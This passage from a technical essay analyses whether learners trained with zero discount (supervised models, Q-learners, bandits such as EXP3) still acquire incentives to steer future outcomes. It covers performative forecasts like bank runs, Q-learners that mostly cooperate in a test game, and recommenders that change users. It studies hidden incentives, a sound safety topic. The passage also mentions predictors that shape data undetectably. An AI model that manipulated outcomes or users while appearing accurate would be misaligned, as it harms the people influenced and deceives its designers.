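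Holding the lever just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error at each step and removes σ² from the squared error at the next. If σ² is 1, the reduction is about four times the increase, which favors the learner more than the test game, where it is twice the increase. A learner fails to the extent that it predicts above 0.5.

If the lever is at ŷ and its target turns out to be y, the gradient of the squared error is 2(ŷ − y), which averages 2ŷ because y averages 0. The gradient doesn't depend on the other target or on the next step, so the average update moves the lever towards 0 from anywhere. The experiment agreed with this calculation. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example or a small batch at a time, passed the test and almost never revealed the incentive. Many runs failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which a later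 section covers.

Noise can push the lever above 0.5 even without an incentive, so results need to be compared with chance. With one example per step and a learning rate of 0.1, the lever fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/3 and is above 0.5 on about 7% of steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1 and crossings are extremely rare. Each crossing lowers the loss on the next step, but the update does not make another crossing more likely.

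Old data are also less of a problem than for policy gradient, where stored rewards could favour cooperation. A supervised learning algorithm can score every candidate prediction against every stored outcome, and a period of low variance lowers the loss of all candidates equally. In the forecasting example, training on all past outcomes instead of the latest ones still leads to 2, but more slowly.

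### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome it is scored against. That effect falls within the episode, so a zero discount factor doesn't exclude it. *Non-myopia stories* therefore separates myopia, which concerns later episodes, from "consequence-blindness", which means not caring about the consequences of one's predictions at all.

In the forecasting example, policy gradient with γ = 0 can differ from supervised training when it chooses the forecast as an action. If people react one step later, the update ignores their reaction and the forecast settles at 2. If they react before the outcome that scores the forecast, their reaction affects the immediate reward and the forecast goes to 4. Ordinary supervised training settles at 2 in both cases because it treats the outcome as fixed.

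Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate such forecasts with a bank run. A newspaper's AI system announces a probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability after the announcement is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

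An announcement is a fixed point if it equals the probability that results from it. The fixed points here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Announcements between these points differ slightly from the resulting probability. Announcing 0.5 leads to a true probability of 0.476, and announcing 0.7 leads to 0.718.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule, the quadratic score, equals twice the probability given to what happened, minus p² and (1 − p)², where p is the announced probability. In the bank example, a forecaster that maximized this score would announce that a run is certain, which would overstate the risk and cause the panic. The true probability of a run would then be 0.946, and the expected score would be 0.892, compared with 0.82 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9.

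Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point that isn't the best report. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never an interior fixed point. In 948 simulated problems with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10.

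*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, shows that gradient training behaves differently with a stop-gradient on the outcome. The expected update is a positive number times f(p) − p, so it moves the announcement p towards the true probability f(p) and is zero only when they match. In the bank example, if training follows the average update in small steps, an announcement that starts below 0.6 moves to 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 moves to 0.9. At exactly 0.6 the average update is zero, but any small deviation grows. Whether training ends in calm or panic therefore depends on the starting announcement and not on how well each outcome scores.

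Whether predictions converge also depends on the training procedure. Full retraining replaces *p* with f(p), and it converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. Sufficiently small gradient steps converge whenever the slope is below 1. If warnings of a traffic jam keep so many drivers away that the slope is below −1, retraining overshoots further each time, but small enough gradient steps still converge.

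Treutlein and Hudson note that using the same score in a policy gradient, or in a learned table of the average score for each announcement, would lead to the performatively optimal report, because both methods include the announcement's effect on the outcome.

Relying on fixed points can still lead to harm, since a bank run does the same damage whether the forecaster aimed for it or caused it unintentionally. Treutlein and Hudson accept that oracles, systems that only answer questions, would be safest if they predicted only things they can't influence. For other predictions, they argue that fixed points are still preferable to optimal reports. People can base decisions on an accurate forecast, and designers can try to use the system only where there is one fixed point and it is safe. The system also doesn't choose among fixed points to serve a goal of its own, so a harmful one would be an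 accident of the starting point and the training method.

This reply makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that actively shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, so a designer who checks only whether forecasts come true wouldn't notice the influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between several predictors to avoid performative prediction. This changes the incentives instead of relying on where training happens to stop.

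Noise in the outcomes can determine where training ends even when the average update is zero. Suppose that outcomes always have a mean equal to the forecast, so the average update is zero and every forecast is a fixed point, and a variance of 5 − ŷ as before. With a fixed learning rate, the forecast moves at random, in larger steps where outcomes are less predictable. It eventually reaches 5, where the variance is zero, and stays there. Training therefore ends at the most predictable outcome, much as Ofer's algorithm kept whichever model never failed. The supervised test of Krueger and colleagues can't detect this effect, because the lever's own target has the same variance wherever the lever is.

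## Q-learning: how averaging over past play can favour cooperation

Policy gradient and supervised training both change a model in the direction that would have improved the latest result. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, instead keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth and picks actions by comparing the estimates. At γ = 0 no later reward enters its update, yet some Q-learners in the test game end up cooperating most of the time because their estimates average over past play.

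### The update at γ = 0

Let Q(s, a) be the estimated value of taking action a in state s. The agent takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The algorithm then changes that one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. The quantity in square brackets is called the target. Later reward can enter the target only through the maximum, which stands for everything the agent expects to earn from s′ onwards. At γ = 0 that term disappears and the target is r alone. (Targets with γ above 0 bring in problems of their own, which belong with shared parameters.)

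In the test game the agent can't observe the state, so it has only two estimates, Q(cooperate) and Q(defect). Krueger and colleagues used the sample-average version of the algorithm, in which α is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has taken the action. Each estimate is then the average of all the rewards the action has earned so far.

Their agent followed an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1. On 90% of steps it took the greedy action, the one with the higher estimate, and on the other 10% it picked one of the two actions at random. It therefore took the greedy action 95% of the time and the other action 5%.

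This update is confined in the sense used so far. The change to Q(cooperate) after a cooperative move depends on the reward for that move, not on anything the move causes later. If Q-learning fails the test, the failure must come from the long-run result of many updates.

### Better in every period, worse overall

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy of cooperating with probability p. Each action is drawn independently, so the chance that it cooperated last step is p whatever it does now. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, which averages p − 1. Defecting earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, which averages p − 1/2. Q-learning's estimates approach these averages, which favour defection by 1/2 for every p.

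But a Q-learner's policy does change, because the greedy action switches whenever one action's estimated value overtakes the other's. The averages then mix rewards from periods when the agent mostly cooperated with rewards from periods when it mostly defected. For example, an agent might spend 1,000 steps mostly cooperating and 1,000 steps mostly defecting.

| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
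| **Cooperation is greedy** | 950 times, average −0.05 | 50 times, average 0.45 |
| **Defection is greedy** | 50 times, average −0.95 | 950 times, average −0.45 |
| **All 2,000 steps** | 1,000 times, average −0.095 | 1,000 times, average −0.405 |

Defecting is better by 1/2 in each period but worse by 0.31 overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Most of the cooperative moves come from the period when the hidden state was usually good, and most of the defections come from the period when it was usually bad, so the good state raises the average for cooperation more than the average for defection.

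The gap between the two estimates always comes to

Q(cooperate) − Q(defect) = (share of cooperations that followed a cooperation) − (share of defections that followed a cooperation) − 1/2

With a fixed policy, the two shares are equal, so only the −1/2 remains. Cooperation scores higher whenever the shares differ by more than 1/2, as they do in the table (0.905 and 0.095).

Krueger and colleagues give much the same explanation. An ε-greedy agent tends to repeat itself, so the rewards for repeated actions (0 for cooperating twice, −1/2 for defecting twice) weigh more heavily in the estimates than the rewards for switching. This tendency to repeat exists only in averages that span a change of greedy action. While the greedy action stays the same, successive actions are independent, and the estimates move towards a gap of 1/2 in favour of defection.

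The replayed steps that misled policy gradient in the earlier example did so for the same reason.

### Where the estimates tie

The following calculation approximates how much cooperation this mechanism can sustain, and is not from Krueger and colleagues. It assumes that each greedy action stays in place long enough for the previous and current actions to come from the same policy.

Under that assumption, the chance that a given step is a cooperation following a defection doesn't depend on which action is greedy. Either way, one of the two moves is the greedy one and the other is not, so the chance is

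k = (ε/2) × (1 − ε/2)

The chance of a defection following a cooperation is also k. Let x be the share of all steps so far on which the agent cooperated. Cooperating earns 0 except on the share k of steps where it follows a defection and earns −1. Defecting earns −1/2 except on the share k where it follows a cooperation and earns 1/2. Averaging over the steps on which the agent took each action gives

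Q(cooperate) = −k/x

Q(defect) = k/(1 − x) − 1/2

The two are equal when x² − x + 2k = 0. At ε = 0.1, k is 0.0475, so the solutions are x ≈ 0.11 and x ≈ 0.89. Exploration keeps the long-run value of x between 0.05 and 0.95.

| Share of cooperation so far (x) | Q(cooperate) | Q(defect) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.45 | Defect |
| 0.11 | −0.447 | −0.447 | Tie |
| 0.50 | −0.095 | −0.405 | Cooperate |
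| 0.89 | −0.053 | −0.053 | Tie |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 | Defect |

The upper tie is stable. If x, the fraction of steps on which the agent has cooperated, is above 0.89, defection has the higher estimate, so the agent defects more and x falls. If x is slightly below 0.89, cooperation has the higher estimate and x rises. The lower tie is unstable, since an agent slightly above it cooperates more and moves towards 0.89, while an agent slightly below it defects more and ends up at 0.05. The agent can therefore settle near either 0.89 or 0.05, and its early history can determine which.

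The assumption of long greedy phases is doubtful near the upper tie. If Q(defect) slightly exceeds Q(cooperate) there, the agent's next defection follows a cooperation, earns 1/2 and raises Q(defect). But the defections after it each earn −1/2, and within a few steps Q(cooperate) is usually higher again. So the agent switches actions more often than the approximation assumes. More switching has the same effect as a larger k, which lowers the upper tie, so 0.89 should be slightly too high.

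Even without the assumption, if both estimates are equal, each must equal the average reward over all steps, which is (x − 1)/2. The value at a tie therefore determines how often the agent has cooperated.

The equation also has no solution when k exceeds 1/8, which happens when ε is above about 0.29. With that much exploration, the actions are too random for the hidden state to correlate strongly with them, and defection always wins. The problem gets worse with less exploration, and at ε = 0.01 the stable tie is at x ≈ 0.99.

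The size of the later benefit also matters, even though γ is 0. In the dilemma from *Scheming AIs*, where the agent takes 1 for itself or gives 10 to its successor, the same calculation at ε = 0.1 puts the ties at about 0.056 and 0.944. The lower tie is barely above the 0.05 that exploration alone produces, so very little early cooperation would be enough to start the climb. Relying on γ = 0 to make a later benefit irrelevant would therefore give a designer the least protection when that benefit is largest.

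### Ten runs out of thirty

Krueger and colleagues ran this learner 30 times with different random seeds. In 10 of them it cooperated most of the time and so failed the test. In the failed runs that they plot first, it cooperated on around 80–90% of steps, and the two estimates stayed close together. Over all 10 failures, both estimates stayed near −0.07. By the relation above, if the estimates are equal at −0.07, the agent cooperated on about 86% of its steps, which is slightly below the approximate 89%, as expected.

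In the other 20 runs the agent learned to defect, with Q(cooperate) near −0.92 and Q(defect) near −0.45. The calculation gives −0.95 and −0.45, and early play can explain the small difference in Q(cooperate). An agent that defects greedily for 3,000 steps, the length of the main runs, cooperates only about 150 times, so four or five extra cooperations in a good state at the start would raise the average by 0.03.

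The failures depended on the starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2. They also set the hidden starting state to "cooperated", whereas the standard game chooses it by coin toss. They report that without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

The start matters because the invented memory puts Q(defect) at −1/2, while an agent that opens by cooperating earns 0 each time until it explores. Chance then has a large effect. The first cooperation after a defection earns −1. If the agent has already cooperated 20 times for a reward of 0, its estimate for cooperating drops only to about −0.05. If it has cooperated only twice, the estimate drops to −0.33, and it may not cooperate again for a long time, except at random.

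Once the tie has formed, it seems to last. Krueger and colleagues repeated the runs for 50,000 steps and still found persistent failures, though they say they have no proof that these would continue forever. The approximation suggests that they would last a very long time. After 50,000 steps with 86% cooperation, the agent would need more than 600,000 further steps with defection as the greedy action to bring x down to the unstable tie, and for nearly all of that time cooperation would have the higher estimate. This is because the past is hard to outweigh in a sample average. A small constant learning rate would have the same balance points, but random rewards would keep disturbing the estimates, so an agent could eventually leave the tie.

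Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the game, removed all the failures.

The result is an existence proof in a toy problem. It shows that setting γ to 0 is not enough to make Q-learning short-sighted. It provides little evidence of how often real Q-learners would fail, because the failure rate depends on a start chosen to produce failures. Even for that start, 10 failures out of 30 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 19% to 51%. There seems to be no published replication.

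The nearest independent work is *Learned Collusion*, by the economist Compte (2023). He studies a single Q-learner with two actions, which I call cooperating and defecting only in the sense he suggests.

The agent's opponent is a simple machine that is in either a good or a bad state, and the agent can't observe which. On each step, the good state turns bad with probability 0.01 if the agent cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. The bad state turns good with probability 0.05, but only if the agent cooperates.

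In a run that began under favourable conditions, the agent stayed in the good state for about 600 steps. Once the state had been bad for long enough, the two estimates met, and the agent began to alternate rapidly between its actions. Both estimates were too high for the bad state, and each fell only when the agent took the corresponding action, so the action with the higher estimate kept changing. Exploration didn't cause this alternation, which is the same kind of tie as in the test game. It ended either with a return to the good state or with a long spell of defection, which Compte calls a Q-trap.

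Compte's results give less support to lasting cooperation. In the version most like a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher reward in either state, always cooperating would average a reward of 1.75 per step. Starting from unfavourable conditions, the learner averaged between 1.07 and 1.26 over the last 80,000 of 100,000 steps, depending on its learning rate and exploration rate, and it rarely cooperated in the good state. Compte used constant learning rates of 0.1 to 0.5, so the influence of old rewards faded quickly. His update also includes the value of future steps, so the learner isn't myopic. Getting trapped in defection is therefore a failure for his purposes, but in the test game at γ = 0, ending up in the all-defect state is the correct result.

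### Showing the agent its previous action

The reversal depends on the agent not knowing the state. If it can observe its own previous action, it keeps four estimates instead of two, and each one averages rewards from a single cell of the payoff table. Rewards in this game are deterministic, so each average is exact after one visit to its cell, and exploration guarantees the visits. Defection is then better by 1/2 in both states, whatever mixture of policies produced the data, so the agent cooperates only when it explores, on 5% of steps. This fits the known theory, since the sample-average method is guaranteed to converge on fully observed problems with a separate table entry for each state-action pair, as Krueger and colleagues note.

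The remedy is harder to apply outside a toy problem. A news recommender would have to observe everything about its readers that its past recommendations have changed and that affects their clicks. It would also need a separate estimate for each case, or at least parameters that can distinguish the cases.

Another remedy leaves the state hidden and breaks the link between state and action. On the steps where the agent picks at random, it cooperates or defects with equal probability, whatever happened before. If the algorithm learned only from those steps, cooperations and defections would follow good states equally often, and the gap would return to 1/2 in defection's favour, but 90% of the data would be discarded. Alternatively, the algorithm can keep all the steps and weight each reward by 1 divided by the probability of the agent taking that action. In the earlier example of 2,000 steps,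 this changes the average for cooperating from −0.095 to −0.5 and the average for defecting from −0.405 to 0.

### When the environment responds to the policy

The test game is closely related to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor of the player's policy has already filled the opaque box if the policy is to take only that box, and left it empty if the policy is to take both. Once the contents are fixed, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, but players whose policy is to take only the opaque box end up with more money.

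*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments of this kind, where rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as its action. Self-driving cars are a practical example from the paper. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, careful days would look good, since other drivers couldn't tell which kind of day it was. If all such cars were known to be careful, other drivers might cut in front of them, and careful driving would look worse.

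In their numerical version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking one box corresponds to cooperating in the test game, and taking both to defecting. Multiplying the test game's averages under a fixed policy, p − 1 and p − 1/2, by 10 and then adding 10 gives the same values. The reward in Newcomb's problem depends on the current policy, while in the test game it depends on an action drawn from the policy one step earlier. The calculation of the ties therefore holds in the Newcomb version without assuming long greedy phases.

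Bell and colleagues' main theorem is that if a value-based learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is a best action, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it pays 5 more at every p. The proof assumes that if the agent's policy settles, its estimates approach the true values under that policy, and that in the limit it takes the action with the highest estimate. If another action were better, the agent would therefore eventually switch to it.

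Constant cooperation isn't ratifiable, so by the theorem Q-learning can't converge to it while the agent keeps exploring. This doesn't guarantee the defection a designer wants in the test game, because the theorem covers only policies that converge, and in the failed runs the policy doesn't. When the two Q-values are tied, the greedy action keeps switching, so the agent's chance of cooperating jumps between 95% and 5%. Only the proportion of steps on which it cooperates settles. If cooperation became the greedy action for good, Q(defect) would climb towards 0.45 and overtake Q(cooperate), which would stay near −0.05. The failures are therefore consistent with the theorem, because an agent can cooperate on most of its steps without converging to a cooperative policy.

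Krueger and colleagues kept ε at 0.1 throughout, whereas Bell and colleagues mostly assume that exploration fades to zero while the agent still tries every action infinitely often. Further theorems in Bell and colleagues' paper, which cover learners with a single state and γ = 0, suggest that fading exploration doesn't remove the tie. If the action frequencies converge, every action with a positive long-run frequency must earn the same reward when the agent plays only that action. In Newcomb's problem those rewards are 10 and 5, so an agent whose frequencies converge must end up taking one box almost always or both boxes almost always.

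The theorems don't rule out the first outcome, nearly constant cooperation, as exploration fades. An action's frequency can shrink to zero, even though the agent keeps trying it, if playing it all the time would yield less reward than the action the agent mostly plays. Taking both boxes meets this condition, since each time it becomes the greedy choice, its rewards fall and its estimate drops again. The tie calculation also suggests this outcome, because the stable tie approaches 100% cooperation as ε approaches zero. Neither argument proves that a given learner will reach it.

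By contrast, an agent that stops exploring altogether can converge to taking one box, because it never learns that taking both gives a higher reward. In the test game, an agent with the invented memory that cooperated on its first step and never explored would get a reward of 0 on every step, compare that with −1/2, and cooperate forever.

Some environments have no policy that a greedy learner could settle on. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to whichever of two cities the traveller's policy favours, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge. Bell and colleagues also tested a softmax agent, which makes better actions gradually more likely, on a variant whose only ratifiable policy is a 2-to-1 mixture. This agent converged reliably if its randomness faded slowly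 enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with heavy losses, ε-greedy agents oscillated between actions in longer and longer cycles, and apparently even their action frequencies didn't settle.

Hidden state alone can have a similar effect. In *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Perkins (2001) constructs problems with partly hidden states where Q-learning can't converge to any policy, because no policy is greedy with respect to the values the agent learns while following it. The problem is less severe in the test game, where defection is greedy with respect to the values learned while defecting, and two thirds of the runs reached it.

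Much of this literature treats a learner's failure to find the policy with the highest total reward as the problem to solve, so its remedies can be wrong for a designer who wants defection. Perkins redefines an action's value as the return from choosing it every time the same situation comes up in a run, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses the return from choosing it once. Only locally optimal policies are stable under his algorithm. In a long, undiscounted run of the test game, it would compare 0 per step for always cooperating with about −1/2 for always defecting, and choose cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) likewise takes the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. That can lead to a higher payoff on Newcomb's problem, but in the test game it would make the learner's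 choices depend on later reward, which γ = 0 was supposed to prevent.

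## Contextual bandits and what their regret guarantees imply

Many recommender systems use algorithms that seem designed to consider only immediate reward. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward for that action. In a contextual bandit, it also receives information, called the context, before each choice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the example of a news site. The context describes the reader and the available articles, the action is to display one of those articles, and the reward is a click. The learner looks for a policy that picks good actions in each context. The problem has no next state, so there is no discount factor to set.

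The usual assumption is that contexts arrive independently of past actions and that each action's reward in a given context follows a fixed distribution. There is then no incentive to change later data, as with i.i.d. data in supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues note that bandit algorithms typically make this kind of assumption, with adversarial bandits as the best-known exception. The test game violates the assumption because each action changes the next reward.

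How an algorithm behaves in that case depends on how it turns past rewards into estimates and how it explores, not on whether it is called a bandit algorithm. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 among its bandit algorithms. This is the same algorithm as the sample-average Q-learner with γ = 0 that cooperated in a third of Krueger and colleagues' runs.

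### Three kinds of estimate

The ε-greedy algorithm compares plain averages. Leqi and colleagues point out that it rests on the assumption of fixed reward distributions, as do several better-founded methods. One of these is the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which adds a bonus to each average and takes the action with the highest sum. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus in a common version is

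√(α ln t / 2N)

where t is the number of steps so far, N is the number of times the learner has taken the action, and α sets how much it explores. Actions with few trials get a large bonus, so UCB tries them again without any random choices. With fixed reward distributions, its expected losses from inferior actions grow only with the logarithm of time. On some other reward sequences they grow in proportion to time.

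UCB still compares averages over all past play, so some histories can mislead it as badly as they mislead Q-learning. Suppose a designer starts UCB in the test game from the 2,000 logged steps of the earlier example, in which cooperating had the higher average reward. The log contains 1,000 steps of each action, so the bonuses are equal and UCB cooperates. Nearly every further cooperation earns 0, which keeps the average for cooperating high. With α = 3, and the bonus multiplied by 1.5 to match the game's range of rewards, UCB wouldn't try defecting again for about 10²¹ steps. Without the log, UCB tends to try cooperating one step at a time, each time after a defection, so cooperating earns −1 and its average stays low.

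EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", uses a different estimate. It works with losses, which are rewards turned upside down and rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the test game they are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | 2/3 | 1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 0 | 1/3 |

EXP3 keeps a running total of estimated losses for each action. After taking an action that had probability p, it adds the loss divided by p to that action's total and leaves the other totals unchanged. Dividing by p, which is called importance weighting, compensates for the action being taken only with probability p, so on average each total grows by the loss its action would have brought on that step. EXP3 then chooses each action on the next step with probability proportional to exp(−η × total), where η is a learning rate.

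In both rows of the table, cooperating has a loss 1/3 higher than defecting. The previous action determines the row before EXP3 makes its random choice, so the gap between the totals grows by 1/3 per step on average, whatever the policy has been doing, even after a long cooperative phase. With the learning rate that the survey recommends for a run of 50,000 steps, and if the totals grew exactly at their average rate, the odds of cooperating would halve about every 560 steps, and EXP3 would cooperate about 560 times in total.

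The guarantee for EXP3 holds even though the estimates are noisy in practice. It requires that rewards stay within a known range and that the environment set them without seeing the learner's current random choice. The environment may react to earlier actions in any way, and it may contain another learner, such as a rival's pricing algorithm.

### External and policy regret

Bandit guarantees limit regret, the reward a learner loses compared with some alternative. If the environment reacts to the learner, there are two ways to define the alternative.

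External regret is how much less reward a learner earned than the best fixed action would have earned in the situations that actually occurred. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that no real player could achieve the result used for comparison, because the player would have to take one action in secret while the environment responded to another. A learner can also have low external regret because its own behaviour has made every alternative look bad. They therefore propose policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what it would have earned by taking the same action from the start, taking into account how the environment would have responded.

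In the test game, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in any situation. The best fixed action for external regret is therefore always defection, and external regret equals half the number of cooperative steps. For policy regret, the best fixed action is cooperation, which earns 0 per step in the long run.

| Share of cooperation | Reward per step | External regret per step | Policy regret per step |
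|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 86% (Q-learning's failed runs) | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

External regret and policy regret always add up to 1/2 per step, apart from a small correction for the first and last steps, so no algorithm can make both small. Regret is sublinear if its average per step falls to zero as the number of steps grows. An algorithm must defect on almost every step of the test game to have sublinear external regret, and cooperate on almost every step to have sublinear policy regret.

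This settles two questions from the literature, at least for games of this kind. Arora and colleagues left open whether ordinary EXP3 has a useful bound on policy regret when the environment has a memory of only a few past actions. The test game has a memory of one, and EXP3's policy regret there approaches 1/2 per step, so no sublinear bound can hold for all such environments. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether having no policy regret implies having no external regret. Constant cooperation is a counterexample because it has no policy regret but does have external regret.

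External regret has a natural interpretation for a designer who wants a short-sighted learner, although *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* also describes it as having none when the environment reacts. In the test game, it is the total immediate reward that the learner gave up, taking each step's situation as given, and a zero-discount objective counts the same thing as error. Arora and colleagues criticize the fact that a learner with no external regret may ignore how it changes its own future, but this designer wants that property.

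The match is exact because defection is the better action in both states. When the best immediate action depends on a hidden state, a learner could have no regret against any fixed action and still choose wrongly on many steps. If the learner can observe that state as a context, the designer can run a separate copy of EXP3 for each context, and the guarantee then applies within each one.

### How much cooperation EXP3's bound allows

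Arora and colleagues quote a bound of √(7Jk ln k) on EXP3's external regret over J steps with k actions and losses between 0 and 1, and state that it holds against any adaptive environment. With two actions and 50,000 steps, the bound is about 697. Rewards in the test game span a range of 1.5, so the bound becomes about 1,045. Each cooperation adds 1/2 to the regret, so the expected number of cooperations is at most 2,090, or 4.2% of steps.

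The survey proves a tighter bound, √(2Jk ln k), for a learner that knows the number of steps in advance, which lowers the limit to 2.2%. The limit is about 9% for runs of 3,000 steps, the length of Krueger and colleagues' main Q-learning runs, and 0.5% for a million steps.

These bounds apply to pseudo-regret, the expected loss relative to the single action that is best on average. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) notes that against an adaptive environment, a bound on pseudo-regret doesn't necessarily limit expected regret, because the best action in hindsight may differ from run to run. In the test game, defection is the best action in hindsight in every run, so the two measures are equal.

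A bound on the average over runs also limits how many runs can be bad. The number of cooperations can't be negative, so if the expected share is at most 2.2%, the agent can cooperate on more than half its steps in at most about 4.5% of runs. A variant called EXP3.P has a guarantee for individual runs because it slightly inflates its estimates and always explores some of the time. With suitable settings, its chance of failing the test over 50,000 steps is below one in 100 billion.

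The size of the later benefit matters much less here than for Q-learning. In the 10-for-1 dilemma from *Scheming AIs*, rewards span a range of 11 and giving lowers the immediate reward by 1. The tighter bound allows giving on at most 8.2% of 50,000 steps, and this limit still falls towards zero in longer runs.

A more serious limitation is that the bound restricts the immediate reward lost, not the number of actions that change the environment. If cooperating in the test game reduced the immediate reward by 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same bound would allow cooperation on 75% of 50,000 steps, and bringing that down to 5% would take a run of about 11 million steps. If cooperating didn't reduce the immediate reward at all, the bound would allow any amount of it. EXP3's estimates still wouldn't favour cooperation for its later benefits, but a designer relying on the regret bound alone couldn't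 rule out frequent manipulation that loses almost no clicks.

The bound also weakens as the number of actions grows. With 1,000 possible recommendations and the same payoffs as in the test game, it gives no useful limit at 50,000 steps and takes about 50 million steps to fall to 5%. If each context had its own copy of the algorithm, each copy would need its own data.

### How batching reverses the result

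Arora and colleagues show that a wrapper can turn an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret if the environment has limited memory. The wrapper repeats each action for a batch of τ steps and gives the algorithm only the average result. EXP3 can run inside the wrapper unchanged, treating each batch as a single step.

In the test game, only the first step of a batch follows an action from the previous batch. On all the others, cooperating follows cooperating and defecting follows defecting. Over the whole batch, cooperating is better on average by

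1/2 − 1/τ

whatever happened in the previous batch. A one-step batch favours defection by 1/2, a two-step batch produces a tie, and any longer batch favours cooperation. For 50,000 steps, the recommended batch length is 17. Arora and colleagues' general theorem then implies that the learner cooperates on at least 65% of steps on average, and a direct calculation for this game raises the figure to about 80%.

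A news site could do the same by accident. If it shows each reader one kind of article for two weeks and gives its bandit algorithm the average number of clicks as the reward, that reward includes later effects of the first articles, even though the designer has not changed the algorithm or the definition of a click. If the algorithm learned only from the first step of each batch, the result would again be defection.

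No wrapper can guarantee low policy regret if the environment's memory is unlimited. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the first action alone determines every later loss. A learner that chooses a bad first action can never recover, even though its external regret is zero.

Many earlier bandit models let an action affect only its own later rewards, as when a user tires of a song. *Influential Bandits* (2025) studies a problem closer to the test game, in which choosing one action can change the later rewards of the others. The paper derives a lower bound on regret and proposes an algorithm for this setting. Whether such an algorithm suits a designer who wants confinement depends on the benchmark used to measure its regret. If the benchmark includes the later effects of actions, low regret may require the learner to steer its environment.

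### What the context leaves out

In recommendation, the hidden state is whatever earlier recommendations have changed about the user. The context may reveal some of it, since it can include the user's past activity. According to Leqi and colleagues, contextual bandits for recommendation assume that rewards depend on observable features, often linearly. Related reinforcement-learning systems assume that rewards depend on the recommendation and the user's recorded history, but not on unrecorded states such as emotions.

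As with Q-learning, including the previous action in the context makes even plain averages favour defection in the test game, but a partly accurate record of that action may not be enough. If the context for the same 2,000 logged steps reports the previous action correctly 80% of the time, cooperating still has the higher average within each context, by 0.18. At 90% accuracy the averages are almost tied, and at 95% defecting is ahead by 0.17. A recommender that compares averages therefore needs a fairly accurate record of its own influence before it favours defection, whereas EXP3's bound holds without any such record.

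Leqi and colleagues tested whether this influence exists in people. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate comics from five series on a scale from 1 to 9. Two groups saw the same number of comics from each series in different orders. For one series, the average rating differed by 0.57 points between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84), even though a session took less than half an hour. Both orders were fixed in advance, so no learning algorithm was involved. The experiment shows that earlier recommendations can affect ratings, but it does not show how long the effect lasts or whether it amounts to a change in taste.

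Recent work on bandit recommenders often describes changing users without examining whether the recommender changed them. Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, let the distribution of contexts drift over time. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) gives users different true preferences in each period. Agrawal and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, attribute large shifts in rewards on Dream11, a fantasy sports platform, to external influences that force frequent retraining. Their system has been the platform's default since May 2025. Sporting events surely cause much of that drift, but an algorithm that simply tracks changing preferences will also track the changes it has caused, and frequent retraining feeds those changes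 back into the model.

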